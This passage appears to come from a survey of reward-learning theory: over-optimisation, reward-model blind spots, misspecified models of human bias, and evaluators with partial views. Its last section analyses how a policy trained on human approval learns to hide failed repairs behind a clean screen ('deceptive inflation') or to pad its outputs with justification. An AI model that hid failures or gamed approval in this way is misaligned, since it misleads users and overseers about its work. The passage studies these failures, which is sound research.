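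A ceiling on gains does not show that true reward must eventually fall, because true reward could level off once a policy exceeds the useful budget. To prove that large gains are possible, Aouad and colleagues use a learned reward that cannot be over-optimised on average. This reward gives each response its expected true reward given all the labels, calculated from the correct choice model and the correct distribution of rewards. For any policy, the expected learned reward then equals the expected true reward, so raising one raises the other.

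Developers usually fit rewards by maximum likelihood instead, which produces the single set of scores that best explains the labels and ignores other sets that explain them almost as well. Aouad and colleagues warn that a KL budget that grows faster than log M risks over-optimisation, but their theorem does not prove this. Their fitted law describes only the peak of each curve, so it does not measure any decline after it. To explain a decline, we need to know what kind of error the reward model makes.

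### Two kinds of error under best-of-n

Two hypothetical reward models score outputs whose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. One model is noisy and adds an independent, normally distributed error to every score, with the same variance as the true reward. The other model scores 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining outputs are of a kind that never appeared in the labelled data, and the model gives them a score of 10 when their true reward is −5.

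For the noisy model, the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The best of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. This is regressional Goodhart. The true reward and the error have equal variances, so on average half of the winning score is error and the winner's true reward is about 2.3. That average true reward never falls as n, the number of draws, grows.

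For the model with a blind spot, a bad output wins whenever the policy draws at least one. The chance of drawing none in n draws is 0.999ⁿ, and the winner is then the best of n correctly scored outputs. At n = 16, this chance is 98.4% and the best of 16 averages 1.77, so the expected true reward is 0.984 × 1.77 − 0.016 × 5, or about 1.7. At n = 1,000, the chance falls to 36.8% and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24, so the expected true reward is 0.368 × 3.24 − 0.632 × 5, or about −2.

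| n | Noisy model: learned reward | Noisy model: true reward | Blind spot: learned reward | Blind spot: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | −2.0 |

With the blind spot, true reward peaks at about n = 50 and falls below its starting level before n = 500. The curve has the same general shape as the one Gao and colleagues measured. They too attribute most of the decline in their experiment to failures of the reward model outside its training data.

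An ordinary accuracy test would favour the wrong model. The noisy model ranks 75% of random pairs of outputs correctly, while the model with a blind spot ranks about 99.8% correctly. The second model's average error on the starting policy's outputs is 0.015 points, because it makes an error of 15 points on one output in 1,000. Best-of-n can make any output up to n times more likely. At n = 1,000, it raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to 63%, and the average error rises to 9.5 points.

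A blind spot of this size could arise even with careful data collection. If a developer sampled 600 responses to a prompt, as Aouad and colleagues did, a kind of response that occurs once in 1,000 would be absent 55% of the time.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shifts the distribution in a similar way. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the problem as weighted prediction, in which errors on high-scoring outputs matter far more than in an average over the original data.

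### When maximum likelihood fails

The blind spot was an assumption in that example. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a maximum-likelihood fit can create one even when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Their example has four options described by abstract features, but we can restate it using summaries. Suppose that padding lowers a summary's true reward by 1 point and correct dates raise it by 0.1. The four possible summaries are then worth:

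- plain, with correct dates: 0.1
- plain, with wrong dates: 0
- padded, with correct dates: −0.9
- padded, with wrong dates: −1

The developer collects n comparisons. In all but one, the rater chooses between two padded summaries, one with correct dates and one with wrong dates. In the remaining comparison, the rater chooses between a padded summary and a plain one, both with wrong dates. The padded summary is worse by one point, but a Bradley–Terry rater with β = 1 picks it 27% of the time.

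If that happens, the only evidence about padding favours it, and the maximum-likelihood fit gives padding a positive weight. A policy that maximises the learned reward will write padded summaries, which are worth at least one point less than the best option. Choosing among the four summaries at random would do better, with an average of −0.45. Collecting more comparisons about dates does not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

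The labels in this example contain only the random errors that the choice model predicts, and the problem remains however large n is. If just 50 of the n comparisons had been between padded and plain summaries, the majority would almost certainly have favoured the plain ones, and the fitted reward would have penalised padding.

A pessimistic estimate avoids this problem. It considers every set of weights that is plausible given the data, not only the best-fitting set, and values each policy at the lowest reward that any of these sets gives it. A single comparison leaves the weight on padding very uncertain, so padded summaries receive a low value. The weight on correct dates is well measured, so with enough comparisons the policy chooses the plain summary with correct dates. No rater saw that summary, but the data cover the feature that makes it better than the plain summary with wrong dates.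 Zhu and colleagues prove that, with such coverage, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with high probability.

Their general result depends on coverage, which measures how well the comparisons determine the features that a policy relies on. The data need to cover the features of a good policy, but not those of every possible policy. If the best policy is poorly covered, the policy chosen using the pessimistic estimate still does nearly as well as any well-covered policy. Zhu and colleagues also show that, when coverage is bounded, no other method can improve on the pessimistic method's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor.

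The same analysis explains why an accurate fit can lead to a bad policy. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, the maximum-likelihood fit converges on the truth with an error that shrinks as 1/√n, but this error is averaged over the kinds of comparison in the data. In the example, nearly all the comparisons in a held-out test set would concern dates, and the reward model would predict those choices about as well as possible. The test set would barely test the weight on padding, which determines what the policy does.

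Applying the pessimistic method to a neural network is harder. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network and have no simple way to list all the networks that remain plausible. For more general reward functions, their bound contains an error term that does not vanish as data accumulate. They suggest approximations, including the KL penalty that developers usually add anyway. Liu and colleagues describe another approach, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each score. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is high in the blind spots.

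### Robots that learned the wrong feature

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found similar failures in neural networks with plenty of data. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used each task's known true reward to label pairs of robot movements, then fitted a network to more than 52,000 of these comparisons per task. They gave the network all the inputs needed to work out the true reward.

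The networks passed the usual test but produced poor policies. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-back pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the poor policy scored higher than the good one on the learned reward. The problem was therefore the learned reward rather than a failure of the reinforcement-learning algorithm to optimise it. On the feeding task, for example, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward and −27 on the true one. The policy trained on the true reward scored 124 on the learned reward and 129 on the true one.

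The feeding robot shows how this happened. In most of the training movements, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network could therefore predict the labels using the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. The correct feature was the absolute distance, which is smallest at the mouth. The two distances match as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. Moving the spoon past the mouth lowered the signed distance further, so the policy learned to bring the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

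The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin quickly. For ordinary movements, the network had correctly scored folding the arm below reaching the target, but it had also learned to reward high joint velocity, which the true reward did not. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities, the robot performed much better, though accuracy on held-out pairs rose only slightly. Across their experiments, this accuracy predicted performance poorly, and some changes that improved it made the resulting policy worse.

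These tasks are small simulations, and Tien and colleagues averaged the main results over only three training runs. The tasks do, however, separate the data gap from errors in human judgement, because the labels came from the true reward. The networks had enough data to predict new choices of the same kind, but the comparisons included too few movements that would distinguish the right feature from one that usually accompanied it.

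### Data from the optimised policy

If the danger lies in outputs that the policy reaches only after training, developers should test reward models on those outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that, during training, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so accuracy on a public benchmark with different prompts and responses may be misleading. In the experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, predicted which reward model would produce the better policy much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts did. RewardBench2 accuracy even correlated negatively with improvement in the true reward.

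Developers can also refit the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the original comparisons but gives more weight to those whose responses the current policy is likely to produce. Refitting every few updates gave better results than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting helps when a network cannot be accurate on all outputs and has to trade errors on some against errors on others. It cannot correct errors on kinds of output that the comparisons do not cover.

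Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs can fill such a gap. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose the developer divides the total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is

R = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k).

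The fresh labels add b × d × log k to the gain. Going from one stage to four adds about 1.4 × b × d, and going from four to sixteen adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the stages become very short. The prediction also assumes that the rater judges every new batch of outputs as accurately as the first, which is true of the gold model by definition but may not be true of a person.

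## Systematic human biases and errors in the learned reward

Suppose an impatient person can take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of 3. Each step of delay halves what a reward seems worth to them, so the later reward seems worth 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. If they otherwise follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, they take the immediate reward in 56% of choices.

A learner has to infer the size of the later reward, R, from these choices. It uses the right formula and the right β, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a reward keeps nine-tenths of its value with each step of delay, while the person's discount factor is 0.5. Under the learner's assumption, the choices imply that 0.9² × R = 0.75, so its estimate of R settles on 0.93 instead of the true value of 3. More data reduces the standard error from about 0.25 after 100 choices to about 0.025 after 10,000, but does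 not correct the estimate.

The learned reward predicts the person's choices perfectly in this situation but fails when the delay changes. If both rewards are available immediately, a policy that maximises the learned reward takes the reward of 1, whereas even this impatient person would pick the reward of 3 in 88% of choices. A different β would not fix this. At any positive β, a person who takes the 1 more than half the time must, under the learner's assumptions, value it above 0.81 × R, so the estimate of R cannot exceed 1.23.

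The error grows with the mismatch between the person's discount factor and the assumed one. The estimate is 3 × (person's discount factor / assumed discount factor)², so the learner would estimate 2.93 for a person with a discount factor of 0.89. In this example, a nearly correct model of the person gives a nearly correct reward, but researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether this is true in general.

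### A bound on the reward error

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved two theorems, one discouraging and one encouraging. Both measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the model would predict from the true reward. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. In the example, the person takes the 1 in 56% of choices, while the learner's model would predict 19% given the true reward of 3, which is a divergence of 0.33 nats.

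A discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. However small a divergence one allows between the model and the person's actual behaviour, and whatever data the learner has, some behaviour within that divergence leads to a squared reward error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs a person who follows the model except in tiny intervals around the actions in the data, and who chooses actions in those intervals far more often than the model predicts. The intervals are so narrow that they barely affect the divergence, which averages over all actions. But every action in the data falls in one of them, so they determine the inferred reward.

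For example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown parameter determines whether high or low numbers are better. This person does best with low numbers but greatly overrates a tiny range next to 1. If the only observed choice is 1, the learner infers that high numbers are better.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. The actions in the data have the highest probability density, but they lie in intervals so narrow that the person would rarely choose from them. If 1% of choices fall in these intervals, ten choices in a row will all fall in them about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

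Their encouraging theorem states that, on average over datasets,

squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL,

where the KL divergence is an average over the situations that the person encounters. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters vary, the log-probability of any choice must curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. This guarantees a single best-fitting reward, and a fit that worsens at a minimum rate with distance from it.

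With unlimited data, the bound follows from a short argument. The learner's loss is the average of −log(probability its model gave to the person's choice). No reward can bring this loss below the entropy of the person's choices, and the true reward's loss is exactly KL above that entropy. The fitted reward minimises the loss, so the true reward's loss is at most KL higher than the fitted reward's. By log-concavity, if the true reward is at distance D from the fitted one, its loss is also at least c/2 × D² higher, so c/2 × D² ≤ KL. In the example, the curvature between 0.93 and 3 is at least 0.102, which gives a bound of 6.5 on the squared error. The actual squared error is 4.3.

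Because the bound is on the squared reward error, reducing the model's divergence a hundredfold reduces the bound on the error itself only tenfold. The bound is also very loose when c is small, which happens when choices hardly respond to the reward.

Hong and colleagues explain the log-concavity condition informally. Once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again at higher values. They acknowledge that simple problems can violate this condition. In a three-by-three grid, moving up from the centre is best when the unknown parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Someone who moves up could therefore have a low or a high parameter, and a slight change in the model might switch the best fit from one range to the other.

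They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. The bound is proportional to the difference between the two discount factors, so it shrinks to zero as they converge. But it is far too loose to show how large the error will be. In the example, the bound is 96 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.33 nats.

The experiments are more informative about ordinary biases. In one set, simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal worth 3. A nearer stopping point was worth 1, lava squares were worth nothing, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of this, and others discounted future rewards too steeply. The learner inferred the goal's value as if they had neither bias. Its errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

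Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the flights of simulated players who misjudged their engines or had not finished learning the game.

They also recorded ten people playing and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner modelled the player as a mixture of near-optimal play and this imitation. As the imitation's share rose, the inferred position became more accurate. Some improvement was expected, because at a full share the model matched the imitated player exactly. A nearly correct model could still have produced a terrible reward, but none did in this test.

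Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, so the inferred reward could be wrong in only a few ways. They also did not measure what happens when a policy optimises that reward. Hong and colleagues deliberately avoid bounding the resulting loss in performance, because in some environments small differences between rewards lead to large differences in performance.

### Simulated people with known biases

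*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates a wider range of biases. A perfect planner values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what is likely to follow. Chan and colleagues altered parts of this calculation to simulate people who looked only a few steps ahead, overestimated their control over chance, expected good luck, weighed losses and gains unequally, or cared mainly about the most intense moment. The simulations used 20 small random environments, a five-by-five grid and a driving simulator.

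The learner began with a probability for each possible reward function and updated these probabilities as it observed people's behaviour. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could end up giving the true reward a lower probability than at the start, in which case it would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

Evidence can make a learner worse off, as the example of the impatient person shows. Suppose the learner knows that the later reward is either 3 or 1 and starts with even odds. Because it assumes a discount factor of 0.9, it expects the person to take the immediate reward in 19% of choices if the later reward is 3, and in 55% if it is 1. The later reward is in fact 3, but the person takes the immediate one in 56% of choices. After 30 choices, the learner typically favours the wrong value, 1, by about 20,000 to 1.

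Chan and colleagues fixed the Boltzmann learner's β at 10 in the random environments. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β was especially harmful in their simulations, so part of the damage may come from setting β too high.

Bias can also help a learner that models it correctly. In the driving simulator, a car had to merge into traffic, and the learner chose between four reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four, so the learner still gave the true reward a probability of about one in four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough. A learner that correctly modelled this short horizon gave the true reward a probability of about one in two.

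In the random environments, every bias except the distorted weighing of gains and losses had some strength at which 30 steps of biased behaviour were more informative about the reward than 30 steps of perfectly rational behaviour. Chan and colleagues also prove that, in some environments, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while a particular kind of irrational behaviour identifies it completely.

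These gains require an accurate model of the bias, but an approximate one was often better than the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, knowing the type of bias without its strength was enough. Even a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a fixed planning horizon, made better inferences than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. This agrees with the evidence from Lunar Lander that improving the human model improves the learned reward, at least when the learner considers a short list of possible rewards.

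### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked what a learner could guarantee about the reward it infers if the true reward might be any function of the person's situation, action and outcome. They assumed unlimited data and considered two standards. The stricter one requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while the looser one requires only that the same policies be best under both rewards.

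A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality still meets the strict standard if the person is Boltzmann-rational with a different β from the one assumed. Skalse and Abate prove that any other error in the assumption makes it fail that standard. It meets the looser standard whatever mistakes the person makes, provided that they take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes perfect choice meets neither standard if that assumption is wrong in any way.

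The looser standard is enough for a policy that optimises perfectly in the environment where the person acted, but not for KL-penalised training, where the policy depends on how much better one output is than another. The impatient person fails even the looser standard, because they take the better option in only 44% of choices.

More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that the looser standard fails for a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics (the probabilities of each action's outcomes). The proof did not settle whether a small mismatch might cause only a small error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) addresses this question using the STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are exactly opposite, and close to 0.5 for most pairs of rewards. Up to constant factors,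 the distance also determines the worst loss that could result from optimising one reward in place of the other.

They found that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. An arbitrarily small error in the dynamics has the same effect.

Some reward functions include bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination or take a detour. The true reward includes a bonus of 900 points for entering the detour and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. On entering, a traveller with a discount factor of 0.9 values the later penalty at −900, so the two cancel and the traveller behaves exactly as if neither existed. No amount of data on these journeys could show whether the true reward includes the bonus and penalty.

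At a discount factor of 0.91, the charge is worth −910 and the detour loses 10 points. If the other rewards at stake are only a point or two, that loss determines which route is best. With a smaller mismatch of 0.901 against 0.9, the detour would lose only 1 point, but payments ten times as large would bring the loss back to 10. However small the mismatch, it matters for some possible reward.

Wrong beliefs about the dynamics cause a similar problem. Suppose a person believes that a button opens the left or right door with equal probability. Under this belief, a reward of 10 for the left door and −10 for the right averages zero, and so does the reverse. Both rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour. If the left door really opens 60% of the time, pressing the button is worth 2 points on average under the first reward and −2 under the second.

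Small errors in observing behaviour can also invalidate the guarantee. In the Boltzmann model, choices are almost random when little is at stake, so a very small reward and its opposite produce nearly identical behaviour. Excluding small rewards does not solve this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of amounts that cancel out, leaving either a very small reward or its opposite.

### Why the theorems point in different directions

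These theorems are compatible with the encouraging one from Hong and colleagues, who measure error differently, as the distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object to that measure. Doubling every reward can change the parameters greatly without changing how policies are ranked. Two tiny, opposite rewards have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders.

The STARC distance avoids both problems by rescaling rewards to a standard size, but the rescaling removes information about how much is at stake. If the best and worst summaries differ by only 0.01 points, reversing their order gives the largest possible STARC distance but loses at most 0.01 points. The parameter distance would be small in this case. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the absolute size of a loss matters.

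Skalse and Abate also require their guarantee to hold for every possible true reward, so a single strange example can break it. Hong and colleagues instead average over datasets and situations, and consider the model's error only at the true reward. Their theorem also assumes log-concavity, which excludes the traveller's problem. Adding payments that cancel does not change any choice, so the likelihood is flat in that direction and log-concavity fails. Skalse and Abate call the log-concavity condition opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds.

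The disagreement therefore depends on which rewards are plausible. People's values probably do not consist of enormous rewards and penalties that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such rewards could restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward is not ruled out too. For example, if only one kind of event carries reward, a wrong discount factor does not change which policies are best. They also suggest that a learner could be right with high probability if true rewards tend to be simple and the learner favours simple rewards.

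Lunar Lander is close to the most favourable case because only one number is unknown. A large neural network can represent a huge variety of rewards, so any protection must come mostly from training's tendency to find simple ones. Neither group tested how reliable that tendency is.

Real mismatches may also be large. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of human discounting vary widely. Much behavioural research finds that people discount hyperbolically, with value falling steeply at first and more gradually later, a pattern no single discount factor can reproduce. In the opening example, the inferred reward was less than a third of its true size, even without any hidden payments.

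### Options the person did not consider

A learner can also assume the wrong set of options, as with the woman who took the bus because she had no car. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, point out that people may also overlook an available option. If a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it, she will seem to the learner to prefer it to a cheaper, larger one.

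Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people crossing grids that contained lava. Each person demonstrated the best route in their own set of options, and the learner interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The table gives the average regret, which here means how much less true reward the learner got than one that knew the person's actual options. A negative figure means the learner did better with the wrong set.

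| Who had the best route in their set | Learner's set compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Learner only | Larger | 0.228 |
| Learner only | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set often made no difference to the final route. A few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7, raised the average in the last row. Each row covers only 24 simulations.

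In the worst case, the learner infers the opposite of the person's true preferences. One simulated person had only two routes available, both long and full of lava, and chose the slightly better one. The set of routes the learner assumed were available left out the worse route and included shorter ones with less lava, so the learner inferred that the person preferred long routes with more lava.

A larger assumed set makes this reversal less likely because it will probably contain something worse than the person's choice. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. The table supports this as a way to avoid disasters, although assuming a best route that the person never had still caused an average regret of 0.228.

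These experiments used random sets, which do not represent any particular human habit. In a separate example, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, as the word "goal" might lead someone to do. A better route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The learner assumed that the person had considered and rejected it, and the resulting regret was 0.67.

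### Learning the biases as well

One response to these problems is to infer people's biases along with their rewards, but the opening example shows why this is difficult. The choices determine only that the discounted later reward is worth 0.75. This is consistent with a discount factor of 0.5 and a reward of 3, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 0.93, or no discounting and a reward of 0.75. The choices would even fit a person whose rewards were −1 and −3 and who tended to pick the worse option.

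*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes impossibility theorems that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018. If a learner infers both a reward and a model of the person from one stream of behaviour, some unsatisfactory solutions always remain, even if it prefers the simplest combination. The person with reversed rewards shows why, since describing them takes little more than two extra minus signs.

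The theorems still allow a learner to estimate a bias whose form it already knows. Suppose the learner assumes that the person has a constant discount factor, has β = 1 and tends to pick the better option. It also observes the person choosing between 1 now and the same later reward one step away. The person takes the 1 in 38% of these choices, so the later reward must seem worth 1.5 when it is one step away, compared with 0.75 when it is two steps away. The discount factor must then be 0.5 and the reward 3.

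This answer depends on the assumed form of discounting. If the person discounted hyperbolically, the same reward of 3 might seem worth 1.5 after one step and 1 after two. A learner that assumed exponential discounting would infer a discount factor of 0.67 and a reward of 2.25. Its model would fit both sets of choices perfectly, and only choices at a third delay could reveal the mistake.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases with fewer assumptions, using neural networks and demonstrations from several similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that this proved difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues report that the method improved very little on the Boltzmann assumption, and that Shah's team blamed this on the networks planning less reliably than an exact calculation. Better networks might remove that obstacle, but they would not resolve the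 ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

A more modest approach is to assume the type of bias and estimate its strength. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, knowing the type was often enough to improve on the Boltzmann model. This approach requires someone to identify the important biases in advance and to decide which tendencies are biases at all. A preference for an immediate reward might be a mistake or part of what the person values, and their choices would look the same either way.

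### From demonstrations to comparisons

Most of this research concerns demonstrations, whereas developers of language models mainly use comparisons, which make some of the problems less serious. The developer does not have to guess the set of options, although the assumed set can still be wrong if a rater comparing summaries reads only one of them, or only the opening of each.

A wrong discount factor also matters less for short pieces of text. Someone comparing two finished summaries is not planning a sequence of actions, and the reward model gives each summary a single score, so there are no separate steps whose rewards could cancel. Discounting and dynamics matter again when people compare recordings of a robot or the work of an AI agent over a long task, because they have to weigh early events against late ones and may misjudge what an action will lead to.

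Other biases carry over fully into the learned reward, including the tired raters' preference for longer summaries. Suppose summary A is one point better than B in true reward, but B is 200 words longer, and the raters add 0.75 points for every 100 words of length. They judge B to be half a point better and pick it 62% of the time. If all raters share this bias, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a reward equal to the true reward plus a bonus for length. The fitted reward model can predict new choices as well as any model could and still rank B above A.

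As with the impatient person, the choices do not show how much of this reward is bias. The developer could ask rested raters to judge the same pairs, but would still have to assume that rest removes the bias.

The argument behind the encouraging theorem also applies to comparisons. A single comparison cannot determine several features at once, but the argument holds as long as the average loss over all comparisons curves in every direction. The constant c then depends on the feature that the data constrain least, so a small average error is less reassuring than it sounds.

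In the earlier example, padding a summary lowers its true reward by one point. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 comparisons concern correct dates, and raters judge these without bias. The remaining one compares a padded summary with a plain one, and raters pick the padded summary 60% of the time instead of 27%.

Averaged over all comparisons, the divergence between the raters' choices and the Boltzmann model's predictions is only 0.00024 nats, but with unlimited data the fit gives padding a weight of +0.41 instead of −1. The bound still holds, because c is also about a thousand times smaller than it would be if every comparison concerned padding. However, the model's average error is so small that it barely indicates that the learned reward increases with padding.

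## Approval based on appearances

The tired raters who overrate long summaries would choose differently if they thought a little longer. Other raters would stand by their choices, which fit the Boltzmann formula exactly, but the reward in the formula is how good they believe an output is, or how much they enjoy it. If people sincerely approve of a broken program because it looks finished, the error comes from the target gap, which is the difference between what people approve of and what is good for them. A better choice model cannot close that gap.

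### Judging from a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. For example, an AI agent may run dozens of commands while the user sees only a short log. In the paper's model, the evaluator uses what they saw to assign a probability to each thing that might have happened, then calculates the average reward under those probabilities. The evaluator's choices follow the Boltzmann formula, with these averages in place of the true rewards.

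Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program. A real fix is worth 1, an honest report that the repair failed is worth 0, and a hidden error is worth −1, because the user will rely on a broken program. A real fix and a hidden error both leave a clean screen. If evaluators think a clean screen means a real fix 90% of the time, they value a clean screen at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. At β = 1, they prefer it to the honest report in 69% of comparisons. The reward model therefore learns to score a clean screen 0.8 points above an honest report, whether or not the program works.

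Suppose also that the agent can fix 30% of faults. If it reports every failure, its average true reward is 0.3 and its average learned reward is 0.24. If it hides every failure, the true reward falls to −0.4 and the learned reward rises to 0.8. A policy that maximises the learned reward therefore hides its failures, however many labels the developer collects.

Only a strong KL penalty limits the damage. If the starting policy hides 1% of failures, the optimal policy under the penalty hides 36% when the penalty's weight is τ = 0.2 and 97% when τ = 0.1.

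The evaluators in this example estimate that 90% of clean screens are real fixes, which is slightly too suspicious under the starting policy, where the true figure is about 98%. Under the policy trained at τ = 0.1, only 31% are real fixes, and anyone who knew this would prefer the honest report. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if evaluators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, because average approval would then equal average true reward, but they call this case unrealistic. Collecting fresh labels from the trained policy would help only if the evaluators had found out about the hidden errors.

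### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far the reward evaluators perceive differs from the true reward. Overestimation error is the amount by which an outcome looks better than it is, and underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Each error is zero when the mistake goes the other way.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to another policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to evaluators. The agent that hides its failures fits this definition. Each hidden failure looks 1.8 points better than it is, so the agent's average overestimation error is 1.26, compared with 0 for the agent that reports its failures. The definition depends only on the effect on evaluators, so it applies whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

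A policy shows overjustification relative to another if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true reward. Suppose evaluators are more suspicious and think that only 60% of clean screens come from real fixes, so they value a clean screen at 0.2. After a real fix, the agent can attach a long log that proves the program works, but reading it reduces the user's reward by 0.3. The log therefore raises the apparent value from 0.2 to 0.7 and lowers the true value from 1 to 0.7. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

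Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view, that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that the policy maximises the learned reward. Leaving ties aside, if this policy is worse than the truly best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for the averages of any policy:

apparent reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation.

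The trained policy has a higher apparent reward than the truly best policy but a lower true reward, so its overestimation minus underestimation must be larger. If its overestimation is higher than the best policy's, it shows deceptive inflation, and if its underestimation is lower, it shows overjustification. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of it. The evaluators sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

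### Recovering the true reward from beliefs

A developer who knows what evaluators believe can do better. In the repair example, evaluators choose a clean screen over an honest report 69% of the time, which reveals that a clean screen seems worth 0.8. If the developer also knows about the 90% belief, then

0.9 × (value of a real fix) + 0.1 × (value of a hidden error) = 0.8.

The true values of 1 and −1 satisfy this equation, but so do 0.7 and 1.7, which would rank a hidden error above a real fix. Knowing the evaluators' beliefs is not enough to recover the true values, because the evaluators never distinguish between the two outcomes.

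A second kind of view can settle what the two values are. Suppose the agent sometimes shows a clean screen with a warning, and evaluators think there is a 50% chance that this means a real fix. If they choose it as often as the honest report, then 0.5 × (value of a real fix) + 0.5 × (value of a hidden error) = 0. Only values of 1 for a real fix and −1 for a hidden error satisfy both this equation and the earlier one.

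Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, choices and known beliefs determine the true value of every outcome, up to a constant, unless some change to those values averages to zero under every belief that evaluators might form. If evaluators only ever see the plain clean screen, one such change subtracts 0.3 from the value of a real fix and adds 2.7 to the value of a hidden error. A change counts only if some reward function could produce it, so the structure of the task can sometimes remove an ambiguity.

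Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four small simulations in which an agent installs software and a simulated evaluator reads the log. Standard reward learning missed the best policy in all four. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices had left the reward ambiguous.

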